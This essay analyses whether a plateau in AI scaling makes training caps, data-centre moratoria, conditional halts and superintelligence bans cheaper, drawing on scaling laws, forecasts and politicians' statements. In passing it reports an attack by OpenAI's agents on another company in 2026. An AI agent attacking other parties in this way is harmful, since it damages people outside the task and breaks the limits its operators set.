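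This delay would hold back less progress under a plateau, though runs that use better methods at the same scale would also have to wait. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) notes that the bill has little chance of becoming law in a Republican-controlled Congress. It also mentions a familiar argument against such restrictions, that China would carry on while the United States slowed down. Flat returns weaken that argument for larger training runs, but not for anything else China might do with its chips.

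### Promises to stop if something goes wrong

Several AI companies have promised to halt under stated conditions. In a September press release, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office quoted some of these promises and said that none of the companies had done anything meaningful to honour them. Anthropic promised in 2023 to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if the technology outpaced its safeguards. OpenAI and Meta made similar promises in 2025.

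A company deciding whether to make such a promise has to consider an expected cost:

expected cost = chance that the condition arises × value forgone during the halt

Suppose a conditional halt has a 20% chance of being triggered and would forgo $10 billion, for an expected cost of $2 billion. If a plateau halves both numbers, because weaker models are less likely to become dangerous and a delayed model is worth less, the expected cost falls to $500 million, a quarter of the original. The cost of an unconditional halt would fall only by half. These figures are invented, but the same reasoning applies whenever a plateau lowers both the chance of a halt and its cost.

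A pretraining plateau may not make the condition less likely to be met, though, because the condition concerns what a model can do, and post-training or longer reasoning may still make a model dangerous. Slower progress would at least give the people working on safeguards more time to catch up.

Anthropic dropped its pledge in February 2026. Under the new policy, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This suggests that Anthropic was more worried about losing its position than about delaying a model by a few months. A plateau would ease that worry if it kept competitors from pulling ahead during a pause, but they might still do so with better methods or more chips for inference. Anthropic also made its decision while the best models were still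 improving quickly, so we can infer little from it about what the company would have promised on a plateau.

Other conditions concern rivals directly. The findings of the Senate's data-centre bill include a 2026 statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too. A plateau would meet that condition only if it led those companies and countries to pause.

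### Reporting thresholds, and how many models they will catch

The European Union's AI Act also has a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but it doesn't limit how much compute developers can use. A developer whose general-purpose model exceeds it has extra duties, such as assessing the model's risks and reporting serious incidents. Such thresholds are precedents for counting operations, and they show that governments can agree on a number when exceeding it has few consequences. They aren't precedents for a cap, though commentators sometimes cite them that way.

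The cost of these duties per model hardly changes when returns flatten. The number of models may change a lot. Kumar and Manning forecast how many publicly released models will exceed fixed thresholds by the end of 2028:

| Threshold | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast for end of 2028 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | about 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

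The forecast assumes that the world's compute for AI grows about 4.1-fold a year, and that developers divide their training compute among large and small models much as they did from 2017 to 2023. Its data come from a list of notable models, so it probably misses some. It also isn't limited to models covered by EU law, which excludes, for example, a model released only in China.

A plateau would undermine these assumptions. If larger runs brought no benefit, developers would train fewer of them and the counts would grow more slowly. I doubt they would stop growing, because chips get cheaper and more companies can afford a run of 10²⁵ FLOP each year. Kumar and Manning also consider a threshold that moves with the frontier and covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest run so far. They expect it to cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year, but that depends on the largest runs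 continuing to grow. If they stopped growing, the threshold would stop rising and smaller developers would gradually reach it.

When more models exceed a compute threshold, a reporting rule creates more paperwork, but a cap or pause at that threshold stops more projects. A legislature that turned the 10²⁵ reporting threshold into a ceiling in 2025 would have faced parties with a stake in about 30 models. On the median forecast, the ceiling would affect more than five times as many models by the end of 2028. A plateau might make each project less valuable to its owner, but there might still be more owners to object.

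| Instrument | What it stops | Effect of flat training returns on its cost |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training above 10²³ | Falls, but better methods at full scale remain forbidden |
| Data-centre moratorium | Building and upgrading sites for training or inference | Changes little, and may rise if companies turn to inference |
| Superintelligence bill, temporary pause | Work on systems of 10²⁵ FLOP or more until rules exist | Falls, especially if the pause is short |
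| Superintelligence bill, permanent ban | Systems beyond human ability or with listed dangerous traits | Falls to nothing only if AI stops improving by every route |
| Conditional halt | Nothing until the condition arises | Can fall fastest, if the condition also becomes less likely |
| Reporting threshold | Nothing | Hardly changes per model |

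## How much capability a training cap forgoes

A cap on training runs forgoes whatever the forbidden runs would have added. A scaling law gives an estimate. Gundlach and colleagues use this one:

L(C) = A · C^(−α) + L0

C is training compute in FLOP, and L is the model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token of a text. L0 is the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove. The rest, A · C^(−α), is the reducible error. A sets its size, and α sets how quickly it shrinks as compute grows. Gundlach and colleagues take A = 1070, α = 0.155 and L0 = 1.7 from earlier research.

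### A cap at 10²⁶ FLOP

| Training compute | Reducible error | Removed by the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.204 | |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 0.143 | 0.061 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 0.100 | 0.043 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 0.070 | 0.030 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the remaining reducible error, because 10^(−0.155) is about 0.70. If a developer wants to train with 10²⁷ FLOP and a law caps training at 10²⁶, the developer forgoes an error reduction of 0.030. The previous tenfold increase, from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶, reduced error by 0.043. Under a cap of 10²⁴, the level in MIRI's draft treaty, the developer would forgo a reduction of 0.134, more than four times as much as under the 10²⁶ cap.

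The example doesn't assume a plateau, and the 0.030 would be smaller if it did. The last row is also an extrapolation, because the coefficients are based on experiments from 2022 and the best public comparisons of real models stop at about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

### The same cap measured in years

If better methods cut the compute needed for a given error g-fold each year, then after t years a run of 10²⁶ FLOP does as well as a run of g^t × 10²⁶ would have done at the start. The capped developer catches up with the forbidden run when

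g^t × 10²⁶ = 10²⁷, which gives t = ln 10 / ln g

If methods improve threefold a year, the wait is about 2.1 years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a central estimate of sixfold a year, and at that rate the wait is about 1.3 years.

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) call this falling cost of a fixed level of performance the "access effect". Training a model to classify photographs with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Cheaper chips account for part of that fall, but they wouldn't raise the performance achievable under a cap set in FLOP.

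The length of the wait doesn't depend on α. If α were 0.05 and the reducible error at 10²⁶ FLOP were still 0.100, the forbidden run's error would be only 0.011 lower, but catching up with it would still take 2.1 years. So flatter returns reduce the capability lost at a given date, but not the time it takes to reach the forbidden run's level.

That conclusion holds only if methods keep improving threefold a year when returns to compute flatten, and they might not. Ho and colleagues place models on a scale of general capability, where each tenfold increase in compute adds about 0.39 units and better methods add about 0.3 units a year at fixed compute. The wait for methods to match a tenfold increase in compute is therefore about 1.3 years. If returns to compute halved and methods still added 0.3 units a year, the wait would halve too. There is a hint of this in their data. Of the three Llama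 families they studied, Llama 3.1 has the lowest return to compute, and the wait based on it is eight or nine months, compared with more than a year and a half for Llama 2.

The main question is whether better methods make compute go further, in which case their benefit would flatten too, or improve models in some other way. Three model families are too few to tell. Ho and colleagues estimate a yearly gain of anywhere from onefold, which is no gain, to fiftyfold, which would cut the wait to seven months.

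### When the frontier would have kept moving

A lasting cap forbids the successors of the 10²⁷ run as well. Suppose training compute would otherwise have grown fivefold a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues cite for 2010 to 2022, and that methods improve threefold a year with or without the cap. Starting from 10²⁶ FLOP, the law then gives:

| Years after the cap | Reducible error with the cap | Without the cap | Difference | Extra years to reach the uncapped level |
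|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.071 | 0.043 | 0.028 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 0.051 | 0.019 | 0.032 | 5.9 |
| 6 | 0.036 | 0.008 | 0.028 | 8.8 |

The difference in error peaks after about three and a half years and then shrinks, because both developers have less and less error left to remove. The delay grows by almost a year and a half every year. Someone who looked only at the error would conclude that the cap was forgoing less capability over time. Nobody could sustain fivefold growth for six years from this starting point, but the two measures diverge long before then.

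*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) also measures delay as the number of months by which a policy postpones a given level of capability. In its model, a laboratory that moves some of its compute into safety research loses less time than one might expect, because its total compute keeps growing and it has more of it when it reaches the later levels. Similarly, in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the first milestone after a pause arrives late by the pause's full length and later ones by less. Under a lasting cap, the compute available for a run doesn't grow, so the developer can't catch up this way.

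METR, which tests what AI systems can do, measures a model's capability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) extrapolates the trend in this horizon to tasks that take a person a month. Halving every model's horizon would delay that point by 0.6 years, while doubling the horizon's doubling time would delay it by 4.8 years. A cap that removes a fixed amount of capability therefore delays progress much less than one that slows its growth, and the two may be hard to tell apart in the first year.

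*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how long AI progress would be delayed if compute grew more slowly. In its model, a company's time horizon grows in proportion to its research compute, so if compute grows half as fast, so does the horizon. Using OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows around 2028, the model predicts that AI will be able to do month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. If the AI has to succeed 80% of the time, the delay is seven years.

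These delays are probably longer than a cap on single training runs would cause. Whitfill and colleagues assume that progress in methods depends entirely on compute for experiments, which such a cap might not restrict. They also rule out AI speeding up research so much that compute stops being the constraint. Their supporting evidence comes from two model families, and the curves bend slightly at the top, possibly because Meta trained its larger Llama models on no more text than the small ones.

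### From prediction error to finished work

Gundlach and colleagues describe a test in which an ideal observer compares two models' predictions with real text. For an improvement of 0.030, the observer would need about 88 tokens to tell, with 95% confidence, which model was better. For the previous step, from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, the observer would need 62. The models therefore differ, but the test doesn't measure whether anybody would pay for the better one.

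A model can gain a new ability with little change in its error, partly because the error is an average over all kinds of text. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of elementary arithmetic. Very few tokens on the internet depend on it, so a model that learns its rules hardly lowers its average error.

Whether returns to compute seem to diminish also depends on how performance is measured. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*. Ten times the compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer on MMLU-Pro by 0.79, which multiplies the odds by 2.2. That would raise a model's accuracy from 50% to 69%, or from 90% to 95%. The odds increase by the same factor in both cases, but the gain in percentage points is almost three quarters smaller in the second.

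Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of the performance of the best models to compute. They also find that better methods helped small models much more, with the compute needed to reach a modest score falling 50-fold among the major developers. On this evidence, a cap would have made frontier models much less capable but done little to hold back small ones. But their data end before most reasoning models came out, and a regression can't fully separate the effect of compute from everything else that rich companies do well.

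Small gains matter most in long tasks. Suppose a model gets each step of a task right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the whole task. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, show that the longest task it can finish with probability s is then about

H = ln s / ln p

With the required success rate, s, at 50%, a model that is 99% accurate per step can manage tasks of about 69 steps. Cutting its mistakes by 30%, which makes it 99.3% accurate, raises that to 99 steps, and 99.9% accuracy raises it to 693. Mistakes per step may not fall in line with reducible prediction error. If they did, every tenfold increase in compute would let the model finish tasks that are about 43% longer, even as the gains in accuracy became tiny.

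The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant and that the model never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues found that the first assumption fails when models keep a running total of numbers looked up in a list. Nearly all the models got the first sum right, and the larger ones stayed accurate for longer. The gains from size showed no obvious sign of diminishing, although the study covered at most four sizes from any one family. Models made more mistakes once their earlier mistakes were in view. Scaling up didn't fix this, but reasoning before answering did, and a training cap doesn't stop a model that can already reason this way from doing so for longer.

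Reliability can also change how people use a model. An employer saves more if they can stop checking every invoice an AI processes, and a small gain in accuracy may be enough to let them stop. This is one way to understand CSET's warning that modest improvements can unlock valuable or risky capabilities. A cap just below such a threshold could forgo a great deal, though blocking the capability is the cap's purpose if it is dangerous.

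In other tasks, the extra accuracy is worth almost nothing. Pilz and colleagues give the example of reading handwritten digits, which computers have done with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s.

### Reinforcement learning follows a different curve

A cap on total FLOP covers reinforcement learning too, and the law for predicting text need not describe it. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single AI chip) on the question. They found that the share of mathematics problems a model solves follows an S-curve:

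R = R0 + (Rmax − R0) / (1 + (Cmid / C)^B)

Here R0 is the share it solves at the start, Rmax is the ceiling, C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, Cmid is the compute that brings half of the possible gain, and B sets the steepness. Close to the ceiling, more compute adds almost nothing, so a cap would forgo almost no capability. But the ceiling depends on the method. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. A company at its ceiling could make extra compute worth buying again with such a change.

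Regulators would struggle to tell whether a model was near its ceiling. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), performance usually flattens only late in training, and a straight line fits the earlier results well. In mathematics, both straight lines and flattening curves predict performance reliably up to about twice the compute used to fit them, but they do so less consistently in coding and planning. A cap may forbid runs ten times larger than anything developers have tried, which is far beyond that range.

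A small disadvantage from pretraining can also grow during reinforcement learning. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models on human chess games, then rewarded them for solving chess puzzles. Models with lower error after pretraining solved more puzzles after the same amount of reinforcement learning, and models that had seen more games also improved faster. A model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern. The chess models used less than a millionth of 10²⁶ FLOP in pretraining, so this is more a reason for caution than a basis for estimating how much capability a cap would forgo at the frontier.

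### What the extra capability is worth

Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, tried to measure the value of training compute directly. Over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks from their professions, either unaided or with one of 13 models. Having a model raised their basic earnings per minute by 81%. Each tenfold increase in training compute reduced the time per task by only about 6%, and the estimate is so imprecise that the true effect could be zero. Merali (2024), in an earlier paper with the same title, found a larger effect among 300 translators, who worked 12% faster with each tenfold increase. Less skilled translators gained four times as much as the others.

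In the 2025 experiment, when models did the analytical and writing tasks by themselves, each tenfold increase in compute raised their quality grades by half a point on a seven-point scale. The best models averaged above 6, against 3.5 for unaided people. But people working with a model scored about 4.3 whichever model they had, because they improved the weak models' drafts and made the strong models' drafts worse. A cap that prevented one tenfold increase would therefore not have lowered the quality of these people's work, but an employer who used the models' work unedited would have received work graded half a point lower.

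This supports Shukla's advice that companies should look for gains by making better use of the models they have. CSET also notes that people who download free models tend to choose medium-sized ones, even when the same developer offers a larger one, though they may just want a model that is cheaper to run.

Merali projects that AI will raise US productivity by about 20% over ten years. The projection multiplies the share of tasks exposed to AI (19.9%), the share of labour in their cost (57%) and the average productivity gain on each task (175%). The last number starts from the 81% gain and grows as better models cut task times by 8% a year. Merali attributes about 3.5 points of that 8% to better methods and the rest to training compute, which grew about sixfold a year in the sample. Removing one source of progress at a time gives a rough idea of what a cap would forgo:

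| What improves | Average gain per task | Ten-year gain, by Merali's method | Ten-year gain, using cost savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: people use existing models | 81% | 9% | 5% |
| Methods only | 117% | 13% | 6% |
| Methods and training compute | 175% | 20% | 7% |

Merali seems to have used productivity gains in a framework that requires cost savings, and the last column corrects for this. A worker who becomes 175% more productive reduces the labour cost of a task by 64%, not 175%. On Merali's method, freezing training compute forgoes a third of the projected benefit. With the correction, it forgoes about a sixth, and existing models supply most of the total. All of these figures depend on the imprecise estimate for compute. The participants also used a chatbot with few tools, for tasks that averaged 26 minutes, so the results may not apply to AI systems that work unsupervised for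 hours.

Society's loss from a cap can differ from the developer's. Pilz and colleagues point out that where AI models compete directly, as in financial trading, a small lead may bring outsized rewards. If a slightly better model won one fund $50 million that would otherwise have gone to another, the winning fund would pay a lot for the model, but the public would gain almost nothing. In translation, competition likely passes much of the benefit to translators and their customers, so the public could lose more from a cap than the developer's lost revenue suggests. Revenue overstates society's loss when customers use a model for fraud, because the developer still collects its fee.

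### When little improvement means little forgone

The inference that a cap forgoes little capability because scaling brings little improvement is safest when the next big training run would have been the last for some years anyway. The cap then forgoes a fixed amount of capability, which better methods can make up if the cap doesn't hold them back. The inference is also safer if people mostly use AI for work where current models are good enough, or where, as in Merali's experiment, they can't make use of a better one. Drafting a report with a chatbot may be an example of such work.

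A scaling plateau is much weaker evidence that a cap forgoes little capability on long tasks that an AI system does alone. Steady percentage cuts in the system's mistakes keep extending the length of tasks it can finish, even when its test scores have almost stopped rising. The evidence is weaker still if the cap lasts through years in which compute would have kept growing, because each new level of capability takes longer to reach. To estimate how much capability a cap would forgo, a government would need to compare models on the length of work they can finish unaided, since the loss there can be large even when the curve of prediction error is nearly flat.

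## Saying both that scaling has stalled and that limits would forfeit great value

Suppose an investor tells one interviewer that AI scaling has stalled and another that a law against larger training runs would cost the economy a fortune. If larger runs would produce hardly anything new, banning them couldn't cost that much, so the investor seems to be wrong about one or the other.

Saying both that scaling has stalled and that limits would forfeit great value is contradictory only if the same person makes both claims at about the same time. Both claims must also be about training runs, and the forfeited value must come from lost capability, because a limit can forfeit value in other ways. Few public statements meet all of these conditions.

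### Looking for someone who says both

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, is an obvious candidate for someone who holds both views. On a podcast of 5 November 2024 he said that OpenAI had once been far ahead, that six models were now on a par, and that they were "sort of hitting the same ceiling on capabilities", according to an Observer report reposted by Climateer Investing (2024). Four days earlier, he and his co-founder Ben Horowitz had published a joint statement with two leaders of Microsoft, *AI for Startups* (Horowitz, Smith and colleagues, 2024). They called AI "the most consequential innovation we have seen in a generation" and asked governments to regulate only where the benefits outweigh the costs, and to target misuse without putting up barriers to new businesses.

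Andreessen reported a ceiling and opposed burdensome rules in the same week. But the joint statement doesn't discuss a limit on training compute, and someone can dislike paperwork for start-ups without thinking that a compute cap would be ruinous. The ceiling remark also can't be assumed to be his present view, since a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (April 2026) shows him discussing breakthroughs in reasoning and self-improvement, and a coming shortage of compute.

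David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, is the other person usually suspected of making both claims. On 9 August 2025, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5, he wrote that the "Doomer narratives were wrong", as Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reported. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprints the whole post. Sacks observed that the leading models were "clustering around similar performance benchmarks" and that no company had pulled away from the rest. He also praised "strong improvement in quality, usability, and price/performance", and warned that the situation could change. He was denying that any company had a runaway lead, not claiming that progress had stalled. Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* quoted his post and raised the concern that policymakers would accept a popular story of inevitable slowdown. Readers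 could easily confuse that story with what Sacks wrote.

The claim that limits would forfeit great value came a year later, from President Trump. On 22 September 2026 he told the United Nations that he would not stifle "something that will be bigger than the Industrial Revolution", Common Dreams reported. Trump has never based his case on a plateau, and Sacks's post doesn't mention compute limits, so quoting them together would misleadingly make the White House look inconsistent.

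Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* combines low expectations for AI with a high estimate of what limits would forfeit. It dismisses the idea that AI may soon exceed human intelligence and threaten humanity, but warns that hampering AI could block the tools we need against asteroids, climate change and pandemics, including perhaps a universal vaccine. Those benefits seem large for a technology with modest prospects, although a system could design vaccines without being superintelligent. The essay doesn't claim that scaling has stalled.

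Gary Marcus comes closest to making both claims. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) wrote, "Pure scaling has not worked." On 3 September 2026, he opposed Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) called a permanent, unilateral ban on research into superhuman AI "a guarantee of leaving the US behind".

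These claims are compatible because a ban on all research into superhuman AI covers much more than scaling. Marcus wants investors and nations to back "genuinely new ideas" that might make AI reliable, and the ban could forbid those too.

### How both claims can be true

Marcus's reply, that the limit also blocks other research, works for any limit broad enough to do so. MIRI's draft treaty is broad enough, since it restricts research into better methods and caps post-training. A moratorium on data centres is too, if researchers need the chips for experiments. But the reply fails for a cap on the size of single training runs, set where returns flatten, because researchers could still try any new idea that doesn't need a larger run.

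A second possibility is that the value lies in using the models we already have. Sacks expected many applications to solve "last mile" problems for customers, and open models to provide 80–90% of the capability at 10–20% of the cost. AI could therefore be very valuable even if scaling has stalled. But a training cap would not restrict existing models, so this is not an argument against one. If anything, it supports the plateau argument, as do Merali's projections, in which existing models supply most of the productivity gain. Opponents of a halt to new data centres can use this reply, as can opponents of a reading of the superintelligence bill strict enough to take current products off the market.

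It also conflicts with the request by Horowitz, Andreessen and their co-signers to regulate how people use AI. If scaling has plateaued, the value lies in using AI, and rules on training would affect the part of the business that had stopped producing returns. The co-signers could answer that rules against misuse burden only the people who misuse AI, but that depends on how well the rules are written.

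A small chance that scaling resumes may also be worth a great deal. Suppose the chance is 5% and the gains would be worth $100 billion a year for 20 years. A permanent cap would forgo 5% of $2 trillion, or $100 billion. A cap that governments lift one year after scaling resumes would forgo 5% of one year's gains, or $5 billion. These figures are invented, but they show why this reply is strong against a permanent ban and weak against a pause with an end date. However, nobody may notice that scaling has resumed if the law forbids the runs that would reveal it, so governments would need to permit an occasional supervised run above the cap.

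Recent history suggests that renewed progress is a serious possibility. In November 2024 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a conference that "we've hit a wall on pre-training", according to Newcomer's *Our Biggest Takeaways from Cerebral Valley*. About two years later, as Meta's chief AI officer, he wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Wang may have been right both times, since much of the progress in between came from post-training and longer reasoning. But a government that had used his first remark to estimate how much value a lasting limit on total AI progress would forfeit would have greatly underestimated it.

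Anyone who counts that 5% chance of renewed scaling when estimating the benefits a cap would forfeit also has to count it when estimating the cap's safety benefit. If renewed scaling would bring enormous benefits, it would presumably bring more dangerous systems too, so the chance of it raises both estimates.

Rivalry with China is the reply with the most political weight. PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026) reported that Trump, meeting technology executives on 29 September 2026, said the United States must not lose its lead. Someone who believes in a plateau can't easily use this against a training cap, because a Chinese laboratory that exceeded the cap would gain little advantage. The worry is more reasonable for a one-sided halt to data centres, since China could keep adding chips to run its models at greater scale. It has less force against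 a treaty that binds both countries, provided each can verify the other's compliance.

The last reply objects to state power rather than lost capability. Sacks wrote that the most likely dystopian outcome was "a marriage of corporate and state power", in which governments use companies' safety teams for censorship. He wasn't discussing compute caps, but his fear extends naturally to any limit that needs licences and inspectors. MIRI's treaty would require inspections even of fairly small clusters, which would be just as intrusive if the owner had nothing to gain from a larger model. A company's own promise to stop under stated conditions raises no such problem. People who object on these grounds should say that the limit threatens liberty, and drop the claim that it would forfeit great technological value.

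### ITIF's objection to the superintelligence bill

Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). On 3 September, the day of his announcement, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, called the ban "a profound mistake" in a statement by its president, Daniel Castro (ITIF, 2026). Castro expects more capable systems to speed up medicine and science, raise productivity and lower families' costs. He also thinks the bill would "hand Beijing a strategic advantage", because China would carry on.

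ITIF's position is clearly consistent, because Castro assumes that progress will continue when he argues that stopping it would forfeit great value. This is the usual form of that argument, and the public evidence on scaling supports its premise better than it supports the claim of a plateau.

The statement is weaker when it compares benefits with risks. Castro describes AI's benefits as "already tangible" and many of the worst risks as speculative. But the tangible benefits come from existing models, and Casar says the bill wouldn't take those away. The bill would forgo the benefits of future systems, which are predictions just as the risks are. Often the same ability could produce both the benefit and the risk. The Persuasion essay concedes that AI could design both a deadly virus and a vaccine against it.

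Castro could fairly answer that AI has delivered benefits and has not caused a catastrophe. It has caused lesser harms, including the attack by OpenAI's agents on another company in the summer of 2026.

His point about China is stronger. The bill would direct the United States to seek international agreements, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* from Sanders's Senate office, but the domestic ban would not depend on China signing one.

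### The same test for supporters of limits

Supporters of limits can make the opposite mistake to the investor's by claiming both that the next models will be revolutionary and that delaying them would sacrifice little. If those models will be powerful enough to transform medicine, science and the economy, then delaying them by a year forgoes a year of that transformation. The two claims are compatible only if something else makes the benefits unobtainable.

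In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, a March 2026 press release from his Senate office, Sanders described AI and robotics as "the most sweeping technological revolution in the history of humanity". The press release also called a halt to data centres "a reasonable pause", with the stated purpose of protecting humanity. These statements are consistent, because a pause can be reasonable even if it forfeits great value. The press release doesn't estimate how much value would be lost.

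Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, avoids the problem by separating superintelligence from other AI. He says in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that AI in general is "vital for defence, science, and economic competitiveness" and that his draft bill would let its development continue. He thinks no human could control superintelligence. If he is right, people would never have enjoyed its benefits, so a ban would not forfeit them.

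Miotti's position is consistent, but it depends on being able to tell the two kinds of AI apart before anyone builds them. The next large model might be the best research assistant yet and also a step towards a system nobody can control. If a regulator forbids it, scientists lose the assistant. If the regulator allows it, the ban may come too late. Regulators can adopt Miotti's position without giving up much only to the extent that they can avoid this choice.

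Supporters have a simpler position available, which is to accept that the cost is large and argue that the risk is larger. A limit is then worth having when

reduction in the chance of catastrophe × loss from a catastrophe > forgone value

A pause that forgoes $5 trillion breaks even if it lowers the chance of a $1,000 trillion catastrophe by half a percentage point. These dollar amounts are invented for illustration. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20%. At 10%, the pause would need to remove only a twentieth of the risk. If the risk is a hundred times lower than Hinton thinks, the pause cannot break even, because it would have to remove more risk than there is. People can honestly disagree about the danger, but pretending that a pause costs nothing does not help settle that disagreement.

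When Wang warned that superintelligence is arriving, he likewise didn't play down the benefits to make the risk look worse. He said that AI could "become the greatest contributor of progress across nearly every field" and that humanity might lose control of it. He asked the whole industry to leave its "default path", which is much vaguer than asking for a pause.

### Doubting scaling and wanting regulation

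Marcus doubts scaling and still wants strict rules. He told the US Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency. *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off*, which he later wrote with Gonzalez, Hester and colleagues, defends the right of American states to regulate AI. On the day the executives met Trump, he told PBS News that self-regulation wasn't enough.

Marcus (2026) argues in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* that current and near-future machines are "too unreliable" and that people are giving them too much power anyway. His reason therefore doesn't depend on future models being brilliant. He considers human extinction unlikely but worries about AI-made pathogens, wars started by disinformation, and attacks on infrastructure. A plateau doesn't reassure him. If larger models keep making baffling mistakes, scaling won't remove the danger, and a pause in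 building them would lose little that he values.

Marcus therefore comes very close to making the first three claims of the plateau argument himself. He accepts a temporary pause, perhaps for several years, and for a permanent rule he prefers wording by Anthony Aguirre, who campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Under that wording, developers could build more intelligent, general and autonomous systems only after showing an independent authority, "with high assurance", that they could control those systems. This conditional halt would leave room for the new kinds of AI that Marcus hopes for.

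Marcus wants people to boycott generative AI, and companies to stop giving untrustworthy systems access to the internet. Both would give up value that existing models provide, and a plateau in training doesn't reduce that value. A boycott could therefore forfeit far more value than a cap on the next training run, even if he is right about scaling.

He also wants a deal with China, citing the journalist Derek Thompson's doubt that the Chinese Communist Party wants to build an AI that nobody can control. If Thompson is right, the two governments have a reason to negotiate whether or not scaling has stalled.

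## Whether a cap that costs little also protects little

A training run that adds almost nothing to a model's abilities presumably adds almost nothing to its dangers either. If so, a cap that blocks the run prevents little harm, though it also sacrifices little benefit.

A plateau could make a cap cheaper but no longer worth having, because enforcement costs may not fall along with the harm the cap averts. Suppose, for illustration, that a cap on the next generation of models would forgo $10 billion of benefits, require $6 billion of inspections, and avert $20 billion of expected harm. The cap is worth having, because its total cost of $16 billion is less than the harm it averts. Now suppose a plateau halves both the benefits and the harm, but inspections still cost $6 billion. The total cost falls to $11 billion, which exceeds the $10 billion of harm averted.

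Anyone who favours a cap because of a plateau therefore needs a reason to think the plateau reduces the danger less than it reduces the cost of the cap. Supporters of limits have several reasons, though most depend on the plateau ending.

### Insurance against the end of the plateau

Nobody can be sure that a plateau will last. PauseAI's *Mitigating pause failures* argues that pausing early gives the world breathing room if an algorithmic breakthrough comes. On this view, a cap is a kind of insurance. The numbers below are invented and could be in billions of dollars.

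| | Chance | Cost of the cap | Harm it averts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plateau holds | 0.8 | 1 | 0.5 |
| The plateau breaks | 0.2 | 50 | 100 |
| Expected value | | 10.8 | 20.4 |

The expected cost is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 50 = 10.8, and the expected benefit is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 100 = 20.4, so the cap is worth having. If the plateau were certain to hold, the cap would cost 1 to avert 0.5 and would not be worth having, but a 1% chance of a break is enough to make it worthwhile.

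About 93% of the expected cost and 98% of the expected benefit come from the case in which the plateau breaks. People who support the cap for this reason can truthfully say that it will probably cost little, but their case for it depends on the one outcome in which it costs 50. Ordinary insurance costs the same whether or not the house burns down, but this cap costs much more if the plateau breaks, which is also when it provides the most benefit.

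A government could also wait and impose the cap only if the plateau breaks. In the example, waiting has an expected cost of 10 and an expected benefit of 20, for a net gain of 10, compared with 9.6 for capping now. Waiting is slightly better if the government always acts in time. If acting too late means getting none of the net gain, capping now is better once the chance of being late exceeds 4%. The insurance argument therefore depends largely on how quickly governments can notice a change and respond.

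### Small gains and large dangers

Even on a plateau, a small gain in capability could be dangerous. Suppose a cyberattack takes 500 steps and any single mistake ruins it. A model that gets 99% of steps right succeeds 0.7% of the time. If ten times the training compute cut its mistakes by 30%, it would succeed 3% of the time. An attacker who could try 100 times would then have a 95% chance of at least one success, up from 48%.

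The same improvement would be worth little to a business, which has no use for a system that fails 97% of the time. Attackers need to succeed only once, so a gain in reliability may help them before it helps anyone else. If so, a cap on training would prevent more harm than its low cost suggests.

This reply has limits. Defenders may notice the first few failed attacks and block the rest. The attackers' advantage is also temporary, because further gains in reliability eventually make the system useful to businesses too. And regulators would have to set the cap just below the dangerous level, and they can't reliably identify that level in advance.

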